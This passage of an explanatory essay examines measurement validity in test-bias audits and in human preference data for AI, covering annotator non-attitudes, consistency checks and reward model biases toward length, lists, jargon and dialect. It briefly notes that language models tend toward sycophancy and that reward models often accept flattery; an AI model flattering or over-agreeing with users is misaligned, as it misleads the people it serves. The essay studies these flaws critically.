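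The result was slow to change practice. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that the 1999 edition of the main US testing standards, published two years after one of Millsap's papers, still presented equal prediction as a widely accepted definition of an unbiased test. Some researchers had declared the question of test bias settled because equal prediction so rarely failed. Borsboom replies that if groups differ in the trait, equal prediction is a reason to suspect bias. More generally, Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded that studies that use only observed measures usually cannot establish whether measurement bias is present.

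Many fairness audits are studies of this kind. Calibration, which the developer of COMPAS cited in its defence, is a form of prediction invariance. An ideal forecaster who knew each person's group would use the formula above and be perfectly calibrated. Yet the forecasts for two people with the same trait level, one from A and one from B, would differ by (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2 on average, only because they belong to different groups.

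That may be acceptable if the aim is to forecast an outcome as accurately as possible, but it is a serious flaw if the score is supposed to describe the individual. For COMPAS, calibration does not show that the scores measure the tendency to reoffend in the same way for Black and white defendants. Millsap's result does not prove that the scores are biased either, because it depends on a difference in actual reoffending, which arrest records cannot establish.

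### DIF tests for algorithms

A DIF test can be applied to a model's output as well as to its labels. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* treats a model as biased if it gives different scores to groups with the same true level of the trait. Auditors rarely know the true level, so Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, match people on something they can observe. They call it the fair attribute, and it consists of one or more variables that the auditor considers a legitimate basis for the decision. An algorithm shows differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if

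P(decision, given fair attribute and group A) ≠ P(decision, given fair attribute and group B)

As with DIF, the difference can be uniform or vary with the fair attribute. Suk and Han test for it with adapted versions of the Mantel-Haenszel method and logistic regression. They also predict the decision from the fair attribute with a flexible machine-learning model, then check whether the prediction errors differ between groups.

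They tried these tests on an algorithm they built to decide which children should repeat kindergarten. They trained it on 60 facts about each of 11,532 US pupils and on whether each pupil had repeated the year. The fair attribute was a single ability score based on tests of reading, mathematics and general knowledge. The algorithm recommended repeating the year when its estimated probability exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.25 to 0.50.

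At every threshold, the share of children told to repeat the year differed by gender, race, ethnicity and poverty. Comparing those shares can't show whether the algorithm treated similar children differently. When the researchers matched children on ability, all three methods still found differences by gender, race and ethnicity at thresholds of 0.40 or less. The results for poverty depended on the method. Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 could make the algorithm free of DAF. But a higher threshold also selects fewer children, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm became fair.

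Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss a difference that appears only in people with a particular combination of characteristics. Wallin and Huang give the example of a question that shows little DIF by gender or by language background but works differently for multilingual girls. Suk and Han (2024), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning*, extend their framework to such combinations.

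The main weakness of the method is that the auditor chooses the fair attribute. Ability scores are a reasonable choice for a decision about repeating a school year, but if the tests are biased, children with equal scores do not have equal ability. For a criminal risk tool, the obvious choice is a person's arrest record. A tool that gives equal scores to people with equal records would pass, even if one group had committed far fewer offences for the same number of arrests. Zilka and colleagues found much larger racial gaps in risk scores when they matched people on estimated offences instead of arrest records.

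## What human preference judgments record

Two annotators who pick the same AI answer may leave identical records for different reasons. One prefers that answer, while the other has no preference and picks it only because the task requires a choice. A reward model trained on these judgments treats both records the same way. Arrest records have a similar problem, since people with equal records may have committed different numbers of offences.

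### How an annotator's choice becomes a label

For preference data, the institution that makes the labels is the company or research group that hires the annotators, writes their instructions and decides which answers to keep. Two public datasets show how these decisions vary. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of AI answers from conversations with 21 language models. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings of how harmful it would be for an AI to comply with various requests. Both teams recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for paid online studies.

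| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries | 100 people in the United States |
| Pay | £9 an hour | $15 an hour |
| Items | Answers in the raters' own conversations | The same 150 requests for everyone |
| Scale | A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the number hidden | 0 to 100, with an example request at each end |
| Guidance | None on what makes an answer good | Use your own values to place requests between the two examples |
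| Time taken | 70 minutes on average | 65 minutes (median) |

The choice of raters affects how models rank. In PRISM, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings.

Reward models usually learn from one person's choice between two answers, which doesn't show whether everyone would agree or only half would. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The estimates are guesses about other people's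 preferences, so they are a rough standard.

A forced choice also records indifference as a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries and could say that two answers were about the same. They did so in 148 of 821 judgments (18%).

Annotators often work fast. The PluriHarms participants answered at least 210 questions in a median of 65 minutes, or less than 20 seconds per question. Annotators who rush are more likely to satisfice, giving the first acceptable answer instead of a considered one.

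Developers often discard the items on which annotators disagree, or give them less weight. This removes some careless answers, but also hard cases on which careful people differ. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* similarly excluded weak preferences. It used only the 291 judgments in which someone had called an answer "much better", so its reported accuracy of 72.8% applies only to clear cases.

### Three assumptions behind the data

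Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions in the usual use of such data:

1. The annotator has a preference.
2. The task captures it.
3. When annotators disagree, combining their answers recovers the true signal.

Research on disagreement has focused on the last assumption, for example by building models that represent several groups' values instead of one average. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the other two need testing first, because no method of combining answers can recover preferences that nobody had. These two assumptions closely match Borsboom's conditions for validity, that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores.

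Survey researchers began to doubt the first assumption in the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no stable opinion. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick later suggested that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

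Decision researchers found problems with the second assumption. Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments with gambles, he and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. People also respond differently to a treatment when its survival rate is given as 90% than when its death rate is given as 10%. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason.

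A constructed preference still contains some information. If someone picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend different treatments for four kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
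| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot | Improve the questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the answer or the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be settled | Use it for training |

### Similar items with different scores

To find out how common unstable judgments are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They measured similarity by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the texts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

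Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. The other 71 had different answers, nearly always to the same prompt. Participants rated up to four models' answers to their opening message, and a good answer should score higher than a bad one.

The PRISM figure also depends on which pairs the researchers include. A robustness check in their appendix uses the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, and gives a rate of 54.9%. The rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If small differences between prompts caused the different scores, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. The flat rate suggests that most of the score differences come from the answers.

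Only seven pairs of requests in PluriHarms passed the similarity threshold, even though it was lower (0.70 instead of 0.90). Li and colleagues created the requests by rewriting each of several thousand originals at 11 levels of harm, then kept at most two versions of each. Similar requests in this dataset were therefore probably meant to differ in harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs did differ. One pair consists of requests for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the second version is much more graphic. The percentages in their appendix imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings were differences of more than 15 points in the direction they expected. The 35.7% inconsistency rate therefore includes many sensible judgments. Under a stricter classification in the same paper, 78 ratings, or 11.6%, are inconsistent.

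Both datasets also use ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between answers. If someone scores two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, both scores fall by 20 points but the preferred answer stays the same.

### Identical answers with different scores

The paper's most direct test uses 44 pairs of scores from PRISM. In each pair, the same person scored the same model's answer to the same prompt twice, and the answer was identical both times, but the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers sorted the pairs based on content type, answer quality, score pattern, whether there were conflicting ways to judge the answer, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

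| Classification | Pairs | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

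These percentages describe only pairs that the researchers selected for being inconsistent. They exclude identical answers that received similar scores, so the 57% does not measure the share of all PRISM ratings that are non-attitudes. The pairs are also not independent, since one person's three scores for the reply to "Hello" can form three pairs.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues treated inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about a greeting. All 18 pairs with generic content were non-attitudes, which they then present as evidence that their categories are meaningful. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. None of the four pairs about contested values was a non-attitude, which does not support their suggestion that missing preferences are a particular problem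 for value judgments.

Some of the gaps could instead come from PRISM's design. Participants rated several answers to their opening message together, so they might score the same greeting low beside a warmer one and high beside a worse one. Those scores would be constructed preferences rather than non-attitudes.

Later in a conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model to the same message, and the model could produce identical text twice. This may explain why one person gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies to a message of thanks for investment advice, since the same exchange is unlikely to have happened in two separate conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the two ratings in each pair as coming from different occasions, but if some came from the same screen, the gap between them does not show that anyone's view changed over time. Participants may instead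 have thought they had to pick a favourite.

Kirk and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that the ratings capture settled preferences. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for an AI to have qualities such as factuality and creativity. These answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model. Those reasons correlated strongly with participants' ratings of the chosen model on the same qualities, but participants gave both on similar sliders straight after the conversation. The agreement may partly reflect this shared method, as in Campbell and Fiske's matrices. The weak correlation does not prove that preferences are unsettled, because someone who values creativity in general may not care about it when asking for a fact.

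### Reworded requests

People who judge the substance of a request should give similar scores to two wordings of it. One of the researchers judged three of the seven pairs of wordings in PluriHarms to be equivalent. Across 281 pairs of ratings for those three, the two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

| Subject of the request | Average harm, version A | Average harm, version B | Ratings over 30 points apart |
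|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

In the Goldman Sachs pair, one version asks which degrees are common among senior executives and the other asks where the chief executive went to college, so the two are not really equivalent. Both are harmless, so nearly everyone scored them close to zero. Without this pair, the share of large differences rises from 16.7% to about 23%.

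The wording affected the other two pairs differently. In the app pair, large differences in both directions nearly cancelled out, so averaging over enough people would give almost the same result for either version. In the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points, and hiring more annotators would not remove that difference. Some of it may be reasonable, because version A's request to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms could sound more reckless than version B's request to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

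The test also lacks a control. Each participant rated each request only once, so nobody knows how many ratings would have moved by more than 30 points if participants had seen the same words again. The effect of wording therefore can't be separated from ordinary random error in the 16.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small follow-up survey with two reworded pairs and found a statistically significant effect for one of them, but the survey had only 15 participants.

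### Inconsistency and harsher ratings

If unstable judgments were only random error, they would not push the average in any direction. Ghafouri and colleagues report that they do. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

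A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all subjects. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that unstable judgments make the combined ratings too permissive.

Requests on the same theme can range from mild to severe, so someone who distinguishes between them will have more varied ratings, and a higher ratio, than someone who calls them all dangerous. The ratio therefore does not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

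The limits of the scale can also create a link between harshness and apparent consistency. Suppose 11 requests have harm levels of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the five most harmful belong to one theme. A strict annotator adds 30 points to every level and a lenient one subtracts 10, but ratings must stay between 0 and 100. The strict annotator rates the theme 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the lenient one rates it 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The variance of the theme's ratings divided by the variance of all 11 ratings is about 0.03 for the strict annotator and 0.25 for the lenient one. The strict annotator therefore seems far more consistent, although both applied a fixed rule without error.

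Dividing by the person's overall variance does not solve this problem, because the strict annotator's ratings of milder requests still vary. In a theme of mild requests, the effect would reverse, because the lenient annotator's ratings would bunch at zero. The net effect in PluriHarms depends on the mix of themes, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report testing for it.

In their own statistical model, the ratio appears to depend more on the theme than on the person. Differences between themes account for about half of the variance the model divides up, and differences between annotators for about 11%. Age, education, politics and personality predicted almost nothing. These results weaken the case for removing individual annotators, and are what one would expect if the ratio mostly reflects how varied the requests in each theme are.

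The researchers also simulated removing annotators. They repeatedly drew five annotators and classed a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. The paper's headline result is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, 17 labels changed when the draws came only from the more consistent half of annotators, which would be 11.3% of the 150 requests. Another 11 changed when the draws came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons, but the researchers do not state how they calculated it.

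Some changes would occur whichever half Ghafouri and colleagues removed. Li and colleagues had aimed for 64% of the requests to come from the middle three of their 11 harm levels, and small shifts can easily move such borderline requests across the threshold. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would have shown how many of the 17 changes were due to consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering would improve one.

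### What a repeated choice can show

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested more directly whether choices are stable. Ten of its participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so in some of the other 32% of cases they may have become indifferent without reversing their choice.

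Such a result does not reveal how many people lack a preference. If ties are ignored, at least two very different explanations fit the 68% exactly:

- Everyone has a stable preference but picks the wrong answer 20% of the time. The two choices then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- In 36% of cases people have a fixed preference, and in the other 64% they choose at random. The choices match with probability 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

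A third judgment of each pair would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that all three choices match 52% of the time. With four judgments, they predict 41% and 44%, so telling them apart would require a large sample. Converse's low correlations are ambiguous in the same way, since a badly worded question can also produce unstable answers from people who do have opinions.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when their choice is swapped for the answer they rejected. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then had to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the screen showed the rejected answer labeled as their choice. Participants objected to only 9% of these swaps. One person, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate.

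This shows that people's explanations are poor evidence of why they made a choice. It does not show that the choices were arbitrary, because people may forget which text they picked or may not want to contradict what is on the screen. Some people who had not objected to the swap gave justifications that described their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong.

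### Averaging, noise models and inattention

The standard defence of preference data is that errors average out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people react to advertising in AI answers, supports this for random errors. It repeatedly split its data into random halves and calculated people's average preferences in each. The reliability of these averages was 0.975 when the answers labelled the advertising and 0.966 when they did not. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores nine people gave to 300 AI answers had an average correlation of 0.967, so some tasks produce strong agreement even without averaging.

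Averaging votes can identify the right answer even if many annotators have no preference, as long as they choose at random. If 64% of annotators choose at random and the other 36% all prefer answer A, A wins with 68% of the votes. That split makes the annotators look divided, although everyone who had a preference agreed.

Averaging fails when people without a preference all use the same shortcut. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference and pick the longer answer, while 70% of the rest prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer then gets 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of the votes and loses. More annotators would only make the wrong result more certain, and two random halves of the data would agree almost perfectly.

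A more sophisticated reply is that statistical models can allow for differences in reliability between annotators and between items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a single noise term cannot distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that depends on the wording. This is a good argument against relying on the usual data, in which each person judges each item once. It is weaker against a model that includes wording, order and repeated judgments as separate causes. Such a model could represent most of Ghafouri and colleagues' categories if someone collected the data.

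Wu's experiments suggest that the pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. He trained reward models on a public dataset after reversing some of its labels. Reversing a random 10% lowered one model's accuracy on unaltered test data by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, and halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved when about 33% were wrong.

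When Wu reversed the 30% of labels for which the two answers had the closest scores, the smaller model disagreed with the original model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were the 30% with the widest gaps. If annotators are least reliable when answers are close, as the repeated choices tentatively suggest, tests with random errors may understate the effect of annotators' mistakes. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas an annotator choosing at random would still be right half the time.

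Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings than a lack of preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the problem persists among people who pass attention checks. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three checks. The remaining 100 gave average ratings of 92 to plainly harmful requests and 7 to plainly harmless ones, so they were clearly paying attention most of the time. But three checks cannot rule out lapses during 150 ratings, and a lapse could easily explain why one person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

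The PluriHarms ratings also contain stable information about individuals. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's other 50 ratings were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Part of this improvement may come from learning whether the person tends to give high or low scores, which is a stable habit but not necessarily a value.

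People can also be consistent in their own judgments while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. Their agreement on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when they later re-rated pairs with the answers in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Although they were judging similarity rather than preference, the results show why disagreement between annotators is not enough to identify non-attitudes.

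### Repeated, reworded and reversed items

Ghafouri and colleagues propose building checks into the annotation task. Repeating an item tests whether a judgment is stable over time, and rewording it tests whether the judgment depends on the phrasing. Reversing the order of two answers identifies annotators who respond to position, since someone who always picks the answer on the left will pick a different answer when the order is reversed. Another check correlates a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value.

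Repeating, rewording and reversing items each produce a consistency score, which is the share of items on which a person's two responses match. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two ratings out of 100 as a match if they are within 15 points of each other. They group the checks into three tiers by cost.

| Tier | Extra cost | What the developer does | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 5–10% | Repeats 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between | Routine annotation |
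| Targeted | 15–25% | Also writes second versions of 10–15% of items | Important datasets |
| Research-grade | 50% or more | Repeats 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, varies their order, compares groups and interviews 10–20 annotators | New public datasets and high-stakes uses |

Cost is a weak objection to the simpler checks. In the researchers' example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgment, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments, or $250. Rewording can also be cheap, because different annotators can see different versions and the main expense is writing the second versions. The researchers' example of the targeted tier adds only 7–10% to the cost.

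The lightweight tier is better at assessing a whole dataset than at judging individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20 items, the margin of error for someone whose repeated answers match 70% of the time is about 20 percentage points, so the developer could not confidently tell that person from someone choosing at random between two answers. With the 100 repeats per person in the example, the margin falls to about 9 points.

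They also recommend letting annotators answer "unsure" without a penalty, which would prevent some non-attitudes instead of trying to detect them later. If many annotators are unsure about an item, the question may need rewriting.

The consistency checks don't show that a stable judgment measures the intended preference. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on the repetition and order checks, regardless of which answer was better. People who each apply their own consistent but different understanding of "helpful" can also all pass, which is why the most expensive tier adds group comparisons and interviews.

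## What reward models learn from preference judgments

A reward model trained on the choices of someone who always picks the longer answer will learn to score longer answers higher. Its scores will predict that person's choices, but developers who use them to measure answer quality will be measuring length instead.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. Developers fit this number, the reward *r*, to annotators' choices with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt,

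P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

This is a measurement model with the same form as the Rasch model from educational testing. In the Rasch model, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes it, the chance of a correct response depends on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Both models assume that a single scale explains the responses, which is a strong assumption for preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that the reward compresses many qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, into one number.

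The choices determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, because adding the same constant to the reward *r* of every answer to that prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and an explanation of a tax form written for another scores 1, we cannot conclude from the labels that the poem is the better answer.

Now suppose that *q* is the true quality of an answer and that annotators also lean towards longer answers, with a strength of γ per unit of length:

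P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*q*(*a*) − *q*(*b*) + γ × (length of *a* − length of *b*))

If γ is 0.4 and two answers are equally good, the answer that is one unit longer wins about σ(0.4) = 60% of the time. A reward of *r* = *q* + γ × length fits these choices exactly, so the learned reward counts length as quality. An answer that is 0.3 worse but one unit longer gets 0.1 more reward. As with arrest records, more data would not separate *q* from the bias.

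### Opposite preferences

The usual method also treats annotators as interchangeable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the standard assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Suppose that half the population favours answer *a* by a reward difference of 2 and the other half favours *b* by the same margin. The first half chooses *a* 88% of the time and the second half 12%, which averages to 50%. The fitted difference in reward is therefore zero, the same as if everyone were indifferent. If 70% of people favour *a* and 30% favour *b*, again by 2, *a* wins 65% of the time, and the fitted difference is 0.63, the same as if everyone mildly preferred *a*.

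Annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as vague tasks and differences over style. Developers who treat disagreement as error can therefore misjudge their annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated reliability scores of 0.479 to 0.699 for annotators in HelpSteer2, a public dataset. A careful annotator with unusual tastes could get a low score, as could a careless one.

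When two groups' opposite preferences cancel out, an artifact they share remains. If answer *a* is one unit longer and γ is 0.4 for everyone, the two halves of the population choose *a* 92% and 17% of the time, for an average of 54%. The pooled labels then show only a slight advantage for length, and nothing of what either group values. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better preference data, reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. This cancellation may explain that result.

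### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

Preference labels correlate with answer length, and language models tend towards sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The correlation with length cannot show which feature a reward model responds to, because longer answers may also be more complete. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore changed one feature at a time.

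The researchers studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. These two rewrites formed a pair, so any side effects of rewriting appeared in both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

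The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so a high rate is not necessarily a mistake. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only 12.6% of pairs for lists, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness. The average disagreement over all five features was 39.4%.

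The results for flattery were less clear. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, so they did not overvalue flattery overall. But they disagreed with the human majority in 40.6% of pairs, which means they often accepted flattery in different pairs than people did.

The 39.4% probably overstates how often the models clearly went against people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the majority of a three-person panel will still choose the less popular answer 22% of the time, so even a perfect model would often disagree with such a small panel. In four of the five tests, participants could also call a tie, and the researchers' formula counts a tie as a vote against the version with the added feature.

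A reward model also picks the higher-scoring answer however small the difference, so a slight bias can produce a unanimous result, as in the forced choices between faces. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.18. A model that learned exactly this value would pick the answer with jargon every time the two were otherwise equal. Jargon in the training data may also have come with real expertise, whereas the rewriting added technical words without adding knowledge.

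Averaged across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's. The difference in sign matters more than that ratio because it suggests that the models favoured features that people mildly disliked.

### Dialect

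In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They took 1,843 prompts with pairs of answers from RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and translated them into African American Language using grammar and spelling rules. If the translation preserves the meaning, the better answer should stay the same. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

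All the models also scored the original answers higher than the translated ones, even when the prompt was in African American Language. But speakers of the dialect rated texts from one of the translation methods 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning and only 3.01 for naturalness, so the models may have scored the translations lower for awkward writing as well as for dialect.

The researchers also used 2,365 texts written or spoken by people in African American Language, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream English versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts were social media posts without a prompt, so they did not resemble the data that reward models learn from. The evidence that the models are less accurate on translated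 text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they generally score the dialect lower.

A reward model's lower score for answers in African American Language could match what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The model's loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because someone's choice of dialect should not make it worse at recognising a good answer.

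### Values from the base model

Some of what a reward model has learned comes from the language model that developers start with, rather than from the annotators or their instructions. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the original model's tendencies can survive the training on preferences. They scored every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

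One developer trained two reward models on the same preferences, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any training on preferences.

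Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on more data made the gap smaller, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that amount did not close the gap between either model and Alibaba's Qwen. Another pair of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

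One-word answers to grand questions are probably rare in preference data, so the labels provide little information about how to score them, and the scores depend heavily on the base model. Reward models may agree more on ordinary requests. But a company that uses a reward model to train a chatbot also relies on its scores for answers that annotators never compared. For those answers, the choice of base model can matter as much as the annotators' views.

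### Whose opinions the rewards match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the opinions of different social groups. For each survey question, Elle scored every possible answer and converted the scores into shares:

share of answer *c* = e<sup>*r*(*c*)</sup> / sum of e<sup>*r*</sup> over all the answers

Elle then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close these shares were to the answers of 60 groups in US opinion surveys. In a second dataset, PRISM, agreement with participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. In the US surveys, the order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

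This order could come from a bias that the reward models share, or from rewards that barely differ between answers. If a model gives two answers almost equal rewards, each gets a share of about 50%. The model will then appear close to a group that splits 55% to 45% and far from one that splits 90% to 10%, whichever answer the group prefers. Several such models would rank the groups in the same order without favouring anyone's opinions. Groups with more extreme political views did rank low, which is consistent with this explanation. Comparing the reward models with one that always gives equal shares would show how much of the order is due to near-equal rewards.

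### Different values or different readings of "helpful"

Groups of annotators may disagree because they want different things from an AI or because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that a developer might offer each group a different model if the groups have different values, but should rewrite the question if they read "helpful" differently.

In an invented example, someone has lost their job and asks an AI for help. One answer lists the benefits they can claim, and the other offers comfort. The table gives the share of annotators who choose the list. Group B has two columns, one for each explanation.

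| Question to annotators | Group A | Group B, if it reads "helpful" differently | Group B, if it has different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more informative? | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Which is more supportive? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Which would you rather receive? | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Which is more helpful? | 70% | 30% | 30% |

A dataset that contains only the last question looks the same under both explanations. An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) would match people on the answer they prefer to receive, then compare their judgments of helpfulness. If group B reads "helpful" differently, its members will call the list helpful less often than members of group A who want the same answer. If the groups differ only in their values, matched people will agree.

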